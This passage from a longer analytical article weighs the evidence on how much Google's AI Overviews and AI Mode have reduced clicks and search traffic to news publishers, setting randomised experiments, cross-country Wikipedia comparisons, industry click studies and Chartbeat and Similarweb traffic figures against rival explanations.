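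Newman also wrote that hard news was largely exempt. That still looks roughly right for politics, where 7.5% of trending queries produced a summary, and for law and government, at 9.6%. But the rate was 26% for business and finance, 27% for health and 40% for science, all of which newspapers cover. Summaries can also be common during big news events. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched Artemis II, they appeared on 32% of trending queries, more than twice the average. Xu and colleagues sorted queries by subject, not by whether they were about news, so their data don't give an overall rate for hard news.

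### What happens when researchers remove the summary

The best evidence on clicks comes from Agarwal and Sen's experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop, and paid them to keep an extension installed for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. For 396 people, it left Google unchanged. For another 374, it deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure if there was one.

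On searches that triggered an AI summary, people who saw it clicked on an outside website 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose browser extension had removed it. The summary therefore cut clicks by 38%, and it raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. A revised version of the paper reports a 39.8% fall in clicks.

This design comes close to comparing the same queries with and without a summary. Participants chose their own searches, so the queries weren't identical, but the extension recorded whether Google would have shown a summary, and random assignment determined who saw it. When a search triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times), as expected if the summaries caused the difference in clicks on the other searches.

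Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Summaries there reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while those lower down reduced them only from 0.69 to 0.68. Google may choose the lower position for different kinds of query, so this doesn't prove that moving a summary down the page would restore the clicks. The top-ranked result lost about half its clicks when a summary appeared above it.

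The 38% applies only to searches with a summary. The effect on all searches depends on how common summaries are:

clicks lost per search = share of searches with a summary × clicks lost on each of them

In the group that used Google as usual, 43% of searches showed a summary, so the loss was 0.43 × (0.61 − 0.38), or about 0.10 clicks per search. Without summaries, that group would have made about 0.62 clicks per search, so the overall fall was about 16%. The fall will grow if Google shows summaries more often, even if people respond to each one the same way.

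Participants whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 on ordinary Google, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. Many of these participants removed or bypassed the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive. About 30% of their searches led to an outside click, far more than Semrush's 6–8%, possibly because the extension sent every search to AI Mode, including those meant only to reach a particular website.

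The experiment left out phones, where most searches take place, and covered websites in general, so the result may be somewhat different for news sites. But Liu reports that a second randomised experiment, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, also found a cut of about 40% on searches with a summary.

### The Wikipedia comparison

Google's staggered launch of AI Overviews also created a natural experiment by splitting users into comparable groups. American users got the feature in May 2024, while users in Germany and France got it later. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared monthly search-engine traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with search-engine traffic to the German versions from December 2023 to December 2024, then repeated the comparison with the French versions.

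Search visits to the English articles fell 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Xu and colleagues cite this study for a fall of about 15%, but its October 2026 version gives the smaller figures. The method compares the same articles but not the same queries, because Wikipedia's data don't include what people typed.

Wikipedia's 5% fall is compatible with the 38% fall because it averages over many visits that no summary could have affected. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%, and Google showed summaries on only some of their searches. Wikipedia is also among the sites the summaries cite most, so it may have regained more visits than a typical newspaper.

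The size of the estimate depends on the comparison language. The fall was 16.5% when measured against Japanese articles over a shorter period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that result only as support for the direction of the effect, since Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience.

### Studies that compare different searches

Most of the widely quoted figures come from comparing searches that produced an AI summary with searches that didn't. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center studied people's browsing records. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, by Law for the search-data company Ahrefs, used click data on 300,000 keywords. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, compared click-through rates in September 2025.

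| Study | What it counts | No summary | Summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a results page that led to a click on a search result | 15% | 8% | −47% |
| Ahrefs | Click-through rate of the top result on desktop | 3.7% (estimated) | 1.6% | −58% |
| Seer Interactive | Click-through rate of ordinary results | 1.62% | 0.61% | −62% |

Pew followed 900 American adults throughout March 2025 and published the results that July. The participants ran 68,879 distinct searches, and about 18% of all searches produced an AI summary. On results pages with a summary, about 1% of visits led to a click on one of the summary's first three links, and about 8% led to a click on an ordinary result. On pages without a summary, 15% of visits led to a click on a result. The 1% figure became famous as the share of people who click on a summary's sources, but it is a share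 of visits and excludes clicks on any links after the first three. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google dismissed the study for using "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Such comparisons can be skewed, because summaries mostly appear on questions, and people who ask questions may be less likely to click anyway. But when Chapekis and colleagues later controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, the odds of a click on short keyword searches were still roughly half as high with a summary as without one. They also collected the results pages in April, after the browsing had taken place, so they must have misclassified some searches, which would normally make searches with and without summaries look more alike than they were.

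Ahrefs dealt with the problem by measuring change over time. It took 150,000 keywords that had a summary in December 2025 and another 150,000 informational keywords that didn't, and compared both sets with December 2023, before Google launched the summaries. The click-through rate of the top result on the keywords without a summary fell from 7.57% to 3.89%. Ahrefs assumed that the other set would have fallen in the same proportion:

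expected rate = 7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) ≈ 3.73%

The actual rate was 1.57%, which is 58% lower. The loss shrank further down the page, to 19% for the tenth result.

In the comparison group of Ahrefs' study, searches with no AI Overview, top results still lost nearly half their click-through rate. Seer also found that queries without a summary lost 41% of their click-through rate in the year to September 2025. Something besides the summary on the page was also reducing clicks, so a publisher who blames AI Overviews for the whole fall in its click-through rate is probably overstating their effect.

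### Counting searches that end without a click

*In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), by the audience-research company SparkToro, put the zero-click share of American Google searches at 60.45% in 2024 and 68.01% in the first four months of 2026. The share that did end in a click therefore fell by about a fifth, from 39.55% to 31.99%. Some of those clicks go to advertisers or to Google's own services, such as YouTube and Maps. Search Engine Roundtable reported that 1,000 searches produce only 276 clicks to the open web. SparkToro's series, the best known on zero-click searches, doesn't separate searches with an AI summary from those without one.

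SparkToro lists several causes for the rise in the zero-click share, including other instant answers and changing user habits, and says that the growth of AI Overviews "almost certainly" made it rise faster after 2024. Its data can't establish that, because neither year's share is reliable enough and the two came from different panels. The 2024 figure came from Datos and the 2026 figure from Similarweb, with different people and devices, and SparkToro calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". AI Mode can explain very little of the rise, since only 0.34% of searches led there. The 2026 data leave out Google's phone app, where SparkToro expects the zero-click share to be higher.

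Semrush, by contrast, found that the zero-click rate on keywords with AI Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to the trade publication AdExchanger. AdExchanger suggested that people may be clicking more as they get used to the summaries. Another explanation is that Google extended summaries during the year to searches where people were always more likely to click. In that case, the average zero-click rate could fall even if summaries still greatly reduced clicks on each search.

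### What publishers report

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, not an average. It also doesn't show whether DMG compared the same queries with and without an AI summary, and the company had an interest in showing the regulator a large number.

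The Professional Publishers Association, whose members include Condé Nast and Hearst, reported much smaller falls to the same regulator. Many of its members' brands had seen click-through rates fall 10–25% in a year even where their rankings were stable, according to Digiday. Comparing each brand with its own past removes some differences between queries, but not the effects of other changes to Google's results page. The range also averages searches with and without summaries, so it should be lower than the experimental 38%.

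AI Overviews launched late in France, which allowed a simple before-and-after check. Rijo (2026), in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*, described five sites. One lost nearly half its daily clicks, another fell from about 80 a day to 25, and two held steady. Five sites with no comparison group can't give a reliable average, but they show that the same change can affect sites very differently.

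### Google's reply

Google wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites from ordinary search results had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. It also said that it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly return to Google. According to Google, somebody who asks when the next full moon is may stop at the AI summary, while people with harder questions search more often and click when they want detail.

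Google published no click totals, no definition of "quickly" and no separate figures for searches with summaries. Its claim about total clicks could be true even if news sites lose many clicks, because it also said that users were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts. Average click quality can also rise just because low-quality clicks disappear. If 30 of 100 clicks end in a quick return and summaries remove 20 of those, the share of quality clicks rises from 70% to 87.5% even though their number hasn't changed. That wouldn't explain Google's further claim that the number of quality clicks grew, which outsiders can't check.

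Agarwal and Sen tested whether the lost clicks were of lower quality in the revised version of their experiment. Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that they found no measurable difference between the two groups in how often people left a site immediately, how long they stayed or how often they returned to search. If the summaries had mostly removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer.

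They found no clear effect on the number of searches either. People with summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks and people without them made about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase and too short to show whether people gradually start asking Google more. But any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made about 16 clicks to outside sites over the two weeks, and people who didn't made about 24.

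The two groups were equally satisfied with Google. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) argues that this result and the lost clicks together refute Google's main defence. Radsch directs a centre at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The traffic evidence supports the argument better than the user evidence, because a survey about general satisfaction could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

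The links inside summaries do send some readers onward. Agarwal and Sen attribute about 8% of all clicks in their data to them. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports the estimate of a website that opted out of those features. However, the site's ordinary listings may have gained clicks after it opted out.

In early December 2026, Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. It said half of the sites that appear in those features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of websites and found this wasn't true of most of them, but warned that they weren't a fair sample. Even if Google's figure is right, it describes only the links that appeared. The new reports can't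 show how many people would have clicked if Google had shown no summary, which is what the experiments measured.

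## How much of the fall AI explains

Newman's report says it is not clear how much of the 33% fall in Google search visits comes from AI Overviews. The randomised experiments measured how a summary affects clicks on a single search. Estimating how much of the fall summaries caused would also require knowing how often they appear on searches that used to lead to news sites, and what else changed during the same year.

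### Searches, appearances and clicks

The number of times Google shows a site's links can itself be split in two, which makes search visits the product of three numbers:

search visits = relevant searches × share of them in which the site appears × click-through rate

For the regional newspaper in Leeds, the relevant searches are those its articles could answer, such as "train strike dates". Suppose people make 10% fewer of these searches, the newspaper's share of appearances falls by 5%, and its click-through rate falls by 22%. The newspaper then keeps 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.78 ≈ 0.67 of its search visits, a fall of about 33%. This is less than the sum of the three falls, 37%, because each one applies only to what remains after the others.

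Those figures are invented, but any real fall divides in the same way, and AI can affect every part. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the strike may not search Google. AI Mode has no ranked list for the newspaper to appear in. An AI Overview leaves the list in place but lowers the click-through rate. A publisher that knows only its total search visits can't distinguish these effects from a drop in its rankings.

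Some publishers have enough data to tell whether they lost traffic because they ranked lower or because fewer people clicked. Press Gazette's *UK and US publishers says Google AI is harming website traffic* cites a Professional Publishers Association example of a car publisher whose first-ranked articles lost 25% of their traffic, although its search visibility rose 7%. Lower rankings therefore don't explain the loss. If those articles shared in the higher visibility and people searched as much as before, their click-through rate fell by about 30% (0.75 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.70).

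### How common the summaries would have to be

AI Overviews appear on 10% of American searches, according to Newman's report. If they halve the clicks on those searches, total clicks fall by only 5%. If they reduce them by 38%, as in the experiment, total clicks fall by less than 4%.

At 38% per search, AI Overviews would have to go from no searches to about 87% of them to cause a 33% fall on their own. As it happens, Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appears* reports a coverage of 87% in April 2026. Peec AI, a marketing software company, measured this on 500,000 prompts of its own, and even its two-word prompts produced a summary 65% of the time. Its prompts are clearly not typical of what people type into Google, since Similarweb and Semrush put coverage at 43% and 48% three months later. The choice of queries can therefore decide whether AI appears to explain almost none of the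 fall or all of it:

| Share of searches with a summary | Total clicks lost at 38% per search | Total clicks lost at 50% per search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Newman's report, January 2026) | 4% | 5% |
| 43% (Similarweb, July 2026) | 16% | 22% |
| 48% (Semrush, July 2026) | 18% | 24% |
| 87% (Peec AI's prompts, April 2026) | 33% | 43% |

The table assumes that searches with summaries would otherwise have brought as many clicks as other searches, which was nearly true in the experiment.

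The 2026 coverage figures also postdate Chartbeat's comparison, which ran from November 2024 to November 2025. Americans had had AI Overviews for six months when it began, so only the increase in coverage during the year can explain any of the fall. SQ Magazine reports that Semrush, which tracked more than 10 million keywords, found summaries on 6.5% of them in January 2025, 24.6% in July and 15.7% in November. If a summary cuts clicks from a search by 38%, the increase from January to November would have cut total clicks by less than 4%.

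Keyword trackers may miss a lot of what people search for. If AI Overviews had reached 42% of searches by November, the share Agarwal and Sen found among real users, the increase since January 2025 would have cut clicks by about 14%. Chartbeat's American sites lost 38% of their Google search visits over the year, so other causes would still have had to cut the remaining visits by 28% (0.62 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.72). On these numbers, AI Overviews explain less than half of the American fall, though possibly a large part of it.

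The timing doesn't fit a simple AI explanation very well either. Most of the decline in Chartbeat's data came after mid-2025, but Semrush's coverage figure fell between July and November. Define Media Group's 64 publishers had a 16% drop in the second quarter of 2024. AI Overviews would have had to appear on 42% of searches for the whole quarter to cause that drop, but Google launched them only halfway through. Tobitt reports that Define's total loss since the launch has reached 42%, but AI Overviews aren't necessarily the reason.

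Digiday reported that Google's referrals to publishers from Search and Discover combined grew in 2024, and that three media executives had not yet seen any change from AI summaries. Both findings would be expected if the summaries still appeared on a small share of searches.

AI could explain more of the fall if summaries were especially common on the searches that matter to publishers. A publisher of product reviews told the Professional Publishers Association that summaries appeared for 30–37% of its keywords and that its click-through rate was 25–50% lower when they did. Multiplying the two ranges gives a loss of 7.5–18.5% of its clicks. Hard news, where summaries are rarer, should lose less.

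AI could also explain more of the fall if people were leaving ordinary search for AI Mode and chatbots. Drecksler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches*, reports that Similarweb's count of AI Mode visits rose from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026. But AI Mode was still getting a tiny share of American searches in early 2026. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Padilla and colleagues, who found that people did fewer traditional searches, and visited smaller websites less, after they began using chatbots. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that 95% of ChatGPT users also use Google, so chatbots seem to replace only some of a person's searches. This part of the AI effect is hard to include in the calculation without a figure for how many of those replaced searches would have led to news sites.

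### Other possible causes

People may have lost interest in news after the American election. This is the easiest rival explanation to test, and the traffic data suggest that it accounts for little of the fall in search traffic. A longer decline in interest is a more plausible explanation. The Next Web reports that news was the only major category of website to lose visits over the past year, but the loss was 5%, and the fall in search traffic must itself have caused some of that loss.

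Changes to Google's rankings are a more serious possibility. According to Press Gazette, Enders Analysis used SISTRIX data to examine six British national titles, including the Guardian and the Daily Mail, and found that their visibility in search results had fallen by as much as 80% since 2019. A newspaper that appears less often in Google's results would lose visits even without AI summaries.

Rankings may also contribute to the gap between large and small sites. Chartbeat found that in 2025 search traffic fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at those with over 100,000, as Tobitt reports. AI summaries take the most clicks from the top result, and large sites tend to rank well, so summaries alone shouldn't cause a fall nearly three times as large at small sites. But small sites may publish more of the practical guides that summaries replace,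 and fewer people search for these sites by name.

Clicks have fallen even where rankings haven't, as the car publisher's did. Law's Ahrefs study also compared only results in the same position, so rankings can't account for the gap it found between keywords with and without a summary. Rankings could still account for a good part of the total fall in visits.

Google has also given more room on the results page to features other than ordinary links, such as videos, forum threads and advertisements. The search consultant Aleyda Solis used Similarweb data to compare where clicks went in January 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that text ads and other features might be taking more clicks from ordinary results than AI Overviews were. Solis examined searches for headphones, jeans, online games and greeting cards, where companies have products to advertise. The finding may not apply to news,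 because few companies bid for ads on searches about events such as a council election.

Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements when they removed the summaries, so the summaries were not simply pushing people towards ads. This result doesn't rule out Solis's explanation, because both groups in the experiment saw the same ads. The growth of forums is harder to separate from AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. The summaries often link to Reddit, so AI may have caused some of the shift in attention from newspapers to forums.

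Neither of Seer Interactive's findings on searches without AI summaries reliably measures how much clicks would have fallen without AI. The company first found a 41% fall in click-through rates on these searches, which seemed to be the best evidence for causes other than summaries. Its later report, *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), found that the rate rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. A likely reason is that the group of searches changed. If Google adds summaries to the searches that were least likely to lead to a click, the remaining searches will have a higher average rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Seer also used different samples.

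### Fewer habitual readers

*Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that AI is "not the root cause" of publishers' problems, which are partly "audience-led". Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who writes about search for publishers, points to a long fall in direct and branded traffic. Branded traffic comes from people who search for a publication by name. Somebody who types "yorkshire post" into Google and clicks the top result already wanted to read the Yorkshire Post, but Chartbeat counts the visit as a search referral. If such readers lose the habit, search traffic falls even if Google's results stay the same.

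Data from before AI Overviews give some support for this. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, used an algorithm to find dates when the average level of daily visits to 30 newspaper sites shifted. They found a drop in early 2023. Figures by source showed a moderate decline in direct traffic before May 2024, while visits from search stayed stable.

Clarkson-Bennett's argument that readers were losing the habit has trouble explaining the 33% fall, because search visits held up at first. Something else probably happened later. Zhao and Berman found that direct and search traffic both fell after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024 and released a core update to its rankings that August, but they can't tell from their data which was responsible. They also can't rule out that AI contributed to the earlier decline, since ChatGPT came out in November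 2022.

Define's figures give a rough idea of how much habit matters. Google visits to the homepages of its 15 leading brands fell 19% from November 2024. Most people who reach a homepage through Google have presumably searched for the publication's name, and an AI summary can't easily satisfy that kind of search. This fall is large enough to take the argument about habit seriously, but visits to evergreen articles fell twice as much.

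### Comparing countries

The Wikipedia study is the clearest attempt so far to separate AI from everything else that affected a site's search traffic. Average monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 before the American launch to 3,559 afterwards, or 15.7%. Visits to the same articles in German fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, although German readers did not yet have the summaries. The estimated effect is the difference between the two:

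1 − (0.843 ÷ 0.892) ≈ 5.5%

A before-and-after comparison of English Wikipedia alone would therefore have attributed nearly three times as much lost traffic to AI as the comparison with German Wikipedia does. Some of the fall that the two editions shared was probably seasonal, since the earlier period ran from December to April.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also repeated their analysis as if the launch had happened in March 2024 and found no significant effect, as a sound method should. But their result depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved together. The estimated effect stays distinguishable from zero only if unrelated divergences after the launch were at most about 40% as large as the largest one before it, which is not a wide margin. The result also covers 2024, when Google showed AI summaries much less often than it does now.

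Germany got the AI summaries in March 2025. SISTRIX's *AI Overviews in Germany* found that, on average, 57% of searches there led to a click on an ordinary result, compared with 33% of searches with a summary. According to PPC Land, SISTRIX found an average loss of 6.6% of clicks across all keywords, including those without summaries. European sites tracked by Chartbeat lost 17% of their search visits in the year to November 2025. If Germany was typical of Europe, the summaries account for somewhat more than a third of that fall. This estimate could be too high because SISTRIX compared different searches, and people may have clicked on fewer results for the searches that now produce summaries even before the summaries appeared.

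Google's AI summaries reached France in July 2026, sixteen months after they reached Germany and Italy, so French news sites would make a good comparison group for that period. If they lost as much search traffic as German or Italian sites, Google's AI features are unlikely to be the main cause. Chartbeat's published figures combine the European countries, so they can't be used for this comparison.

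The weeks after the French launch are less informative. Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* (2026) reports that Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, said its audience had not dropped suddenly. Arcom, the French media regulator, had estimated losses of 33–38% in other European countries. But Dreyfus meant the total audience, and Le Monde's apps supply 36% of the group's traffic. If a site gets half its visits from search, as Dreyfus said major news sites do, a one-third fall in search visits would lower the total by about 17%. Google also released a spam update in August, so even a site's own search figures would reflect both changes.

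### Comparing topics and opting out

If AI summaries are responsible for the fall, articles that answer simple questions should lose more visits than news reports. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study, commissioned by the Association of Online Publishers, of eight British publishing groups. Their Google search referrals fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Guides and how-to articles lost more than 20% (finance how-tos lost 52%), while ordinary reporting lost 4% and opinion pieces gained 4%. According to The Desk (2025), an American survey by Digital Content Next found a similar pattern over eight weeks in May and June 2025, when median Google referrals fell 7% at news brands and 14% at other brands.

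The pattern by type of article fits the AI explanation well, but the British results by topic are mixed. Visits to health articles rose 7%, although health queries often produce AI summaries. Travel rose 22% and sport 37%. The study compared winter with spring, so its results also reflect summer holidays and the sporting calendar. Comparing each quarter with the same one a year earlier would have been more convincing.

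Website owners can now test the effect of leaving Google's AI features, using a control that has been open to sites worldwide since 31 August 2026, according to Airefs (2026). Comparing sites that opt out with sites that stay in would still be misleading if those that leave were already losing the most traffic. A more basic problem is that when the Leeds newspaper opts out, Google can still show a summary about the strike that draws on other sites. The newspaper could therefore measure how much traffic a link in the summary brings, but not how much traffic it loses because the summary exists. A control for individual pages, due in March 2027, will let publishers choose pages at random and measure the value of those links properly.

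## What happened to search traffic in 2026

Google search visits to publishers fell 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, more than twice the yearly rate of about 17% implied by the media leaders' forecast. The figure comes from Chartbeat's 2026 Publisher Playbook, which uses two years of data. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the playbook covers hundreds of publishers and that the fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. The previous year's fall was therefore about 20%, and search visits fell by roughly half over the two years (0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48).

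A 40% fall each year for three years would remove 78% of search visits (1 − 0.60³ ≈ 0.78). Only about a fifth of the media leaders expected to lose more than 75%.

Chartbeat's yearly comparisons have become steadily worse:

| Twelve months to | Change in Google Search visits | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about −20% | Hundreds of publishers |
| November 2025 | −33% | 2,576 news sites |
| December 2025 | −34% | Over 4,000 sites, not only news |
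| July 2026 | −40% | Hundreds of publishers |

The samples differ, so the small changes between the middle rows of the table mean little. The first and last rows come from the same report and are better evidence that the decline sped up. The American presidential election also doesn't skew the last row, because neither July 2025 nor July 2026 was close to one.

Page views from Google Discover fell more slowly, by 15% in the year to December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Discover's decline then steepened too, while direct traffic grew.

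### Why the 40% doesn't settle the forecast

The media leaders answered the survey in November and December 2025, so their three-year forecast runs to late 2028. Chartbeat's comparison starts four months before the survey opened, and some of the 40% fall had already happened when they answered. For example, if a site's search visits fell from 100 in July 2025 to 78 in December and 60 in July 2026, it lost 40% over the year but only 23% after the survey (60 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.77).

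The two numbers also weight companies differently, and few of Chartbeat's publishers need have had anybody in the survey.

Chartbeat's quarterly figures for North America give a better idea of what happened after the survey. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) lists the share of page views that came from search engines in each quarter from the first of 2025 to the third of 2026: 21%, 20%, 21%, 16%, 13%, 13% and 12%. The biggest drop, from 21% to 16%, came between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, before or during the survey.

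The share fell from 16% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, a drop of about 25%. A steady decline of 43% over three years would have reduced it by about 13% in those nine months. On this measure, North American publishers were losing search traffic nearly twice as fast as the forecast implied, although rounding means the true fall could be anywhere from 19% to 30%.

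But most of that fall came early. From the first quarter of 2026 to the third, the share slipped from 13% to 12%, a relative decline of about 8%, compared with the roughly 9% that the forecast implied. Someone counting from January 2026 could reasonably conclude that North America was on track to match the media leaders' forecast.

The decline did not slow in the same way in other regions. Over the same half-year, search's share fell from 15% to 13% in Northern Europe, from 38% to 33% in Central Asia, from 28% to 23% in Latin America and from 42% to 35% in Southeast Asia. These relative falls of 13–18% are well above the forecast's pace. Latin America and Southeast Asia also had large falls between the same two quarters of 2025, so part of the change may be seasonal.

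A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer visits, as Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, points out. But Chartbeat says that total traffic in its network has remained steady, so growth in other traffic can explain little of the drop. If the total was also steady in North America, the drop from 21% to 12% in a year means that search engines sent about 43% fewer page views. (This 43% is a measured fall over one year in one region, and it matches the three-year forecast only by coincidence.)

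The regional shares probably include Discover as well as ordinary search, because they are much higher than the 7.3% that Google Search alone supplied to news sites in late 2025. If so, they cover more than the survey question did.

### What replaced the lost page views

Chartbeat argues that traffic "isn't disappearing; it's redistributing". According to its report on the first quarter of 2026, about 41% of page views since November 2025 have come from another page on the same site, up from about 38% in 2024. Dark social, Chartbeat's name for article visits without a referrer, rose from about 7% in 2024 to 10% in January 2026.

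Internal clicks replaced little of the lost traffic. They made up 38% of the network's 7.64 billion weekly page views in 2024, or 2.90 billion, and 41% of the 7.19 billion in 2025, or 2.95 billion. Their share rose mainly because the total shrank. Dark social grew more, from about 0.53 billion to 0.72 billion page views a week on the same assumptions.

Internal clicks also come from people already on the site. A newspaper can keep its page views steady by persuading each reader to open one more story, even as it reaches fewer people. That may be fine for advertising income in the short run, but a subscription business needs new readers it can turn into subscribers.

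Chartbeat also found that direct traffic grew, while Clarkson-Bennett describes it as collapsing. Both could be right if they are describing different sites, or if one means direct traffic's share of visits and the other means the number of direct visits. For example, if a site's total visits fall 37% while direct traffic rises from 40% to 50% of them, its direct visits still fall by about 21%.

### Estimates from outside Chartbeat

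Similarweb estimates the traffic of websites whether or not they are its customers, so its figures are a useful check on Chartbeat's network. Press Gazette used them to follow the 50 largest American news sites from July 2023 to July 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Top US news sites lost 32% of traffic since 2024*, gives the main results:

| | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits, top 50 sites | 4.9 billion | 3.1 billion | −37% |
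| Search visits, top 50 sites | | | −42% |
| Search visits, CNN | 124.4 million | 48.4 million | −61% |

CNN had the steepest fall among the ten biggest sites, averaging about 38% a year, compared with 24% a year for the top 50 together.

July 2024 was a very busy month for American news. A gunman shot at Donald Trump, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, so some of the decline since then is a return to normal. But Press Gazette looked only at the sites that were largest in July 2026, which leaves out any that lost enough readers to drop off the list. That would make the losses look smaller than they were.

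Surprisingly, search's share of a site's traffic barely changed, averaging about 31% in July 2023 and 30% in July 2026. If search made up 30% of the top 50 sites' combined traffic, it brought them about 0.93 billion visits in July 2026. Search visits had fallen 42% in two years, so there were about 1.60 billion in July 2024. Over the same two years, visits from all other sources fell by roughly a third, from about 3.3 billion to 2.2 billion. These figures are rough because they apply an average of the sites' shares to their combined visits. Still, the sites were losing readers through nearly every route, and a change to Google's results page can't directly explain the losses outside search.

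This is hard to reconcile with Chartbeat's steady total. The difference may partly be because Similarweb counts visits, whereas Chartbeat counts page views, including those reached from other pages on the same site. The two companies also cover different sites, and Chartbeat's network is worldwide.

Axios published another series of Similarweb data in September. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows American traffic to leading news sites falling about 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts the number of sites at roughly 100.

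The 47.6 million figure can't be the sites' combined visits for the month, because The New York Times alone had 406.3 million in July. It may be a daily total or an average per site. The percentage is the same either way, but it covers all visits rather than search visits, and it is measured from the month of the presidential election. Flynn and Fischer blame technology companies for moving users to AI interfaces. Abu-Fadel notes that the data don't show why each visit disappeared or where the users went.

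### The projection for British publishers

The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, projected in July 2026 that page views from Google to leading UK publishers would halve by the third quarter of 2027. Reeves says the association commissioned a consultancy, DJB Strategies, to analyse six months of traffic at eight publishing groups. The data covered 10.8 billion page views, about 80% of the groups' traffic after the analysts removed rarely visited pages.

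The association assumed that the 7.1% fall in Google search referrals between the first two quarters of 2025 would repeat every quarter:

0.929¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

Ten quarters after the first quarter of 2025 is the third quarter of 2027, so the arithmetic is correct. But the projection is based on a single quarter's change and uses no data from 2026. The association also represents companies that want better terms from Google. The projection implies a fall of about 26% a year, which is faster than the media leaders forecast but slower than the fall Chartbeat later measured.

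### Which publishers lost most

Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic, according to Chartbeat's figures for three sizes of publisher, which Search Engine Land reported. VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, confirms that the losses built up over two years, not in 2025 alone.

| Daily page views | Search visits lost in two years | Average per year |
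|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | 37% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 47% | 27% |
| Over 100,000 | 22% | 12% |

The 12% figure for large sites, which looks milder than the forecast, probably reflects a rise followed by a steep fall. Large sites presumably supply most of Chartbeat's page views, and Google Search visits to its network fell 34% in the last year. An 18% rise followed by a 34% fall would leave a two-year loss of 22% (1.18 × 0.66 ≈ 0.78). Large publishers may therefore have lost search visits in 2025 at close to the overall rate.

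Chartbeat attributes the larger publishers' better results to their well-known names and their investment in products that reach readers directly, according to PPC Land (2026). Readers who subscribe to a newsletter or open an app don't need Google to find the site, while a small site's readers often first found it through search.

Practical articles have done worst, both at Define Media Group's American brands and in the British study. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reports on a large publisher best known for technology and product reviews, the kind of article an AI answer can condense.

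Hard-news brands can also lose much of their search traffic. CNN lost 61% of its search visits. People, which mostly covers celebrities and lifestyle, had 10% more total visits in July 2026 than three years earlier. A news brand may get much of its search traffic from guides and explainers, and a celebrity magazine may have regular readers who don't arrive through search.

Regional differences are large too. These are the shares of page views that came from search in Chartbeat's ten regions:

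| Region | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 21% | 12% | −43% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% | −38% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% | −32% |
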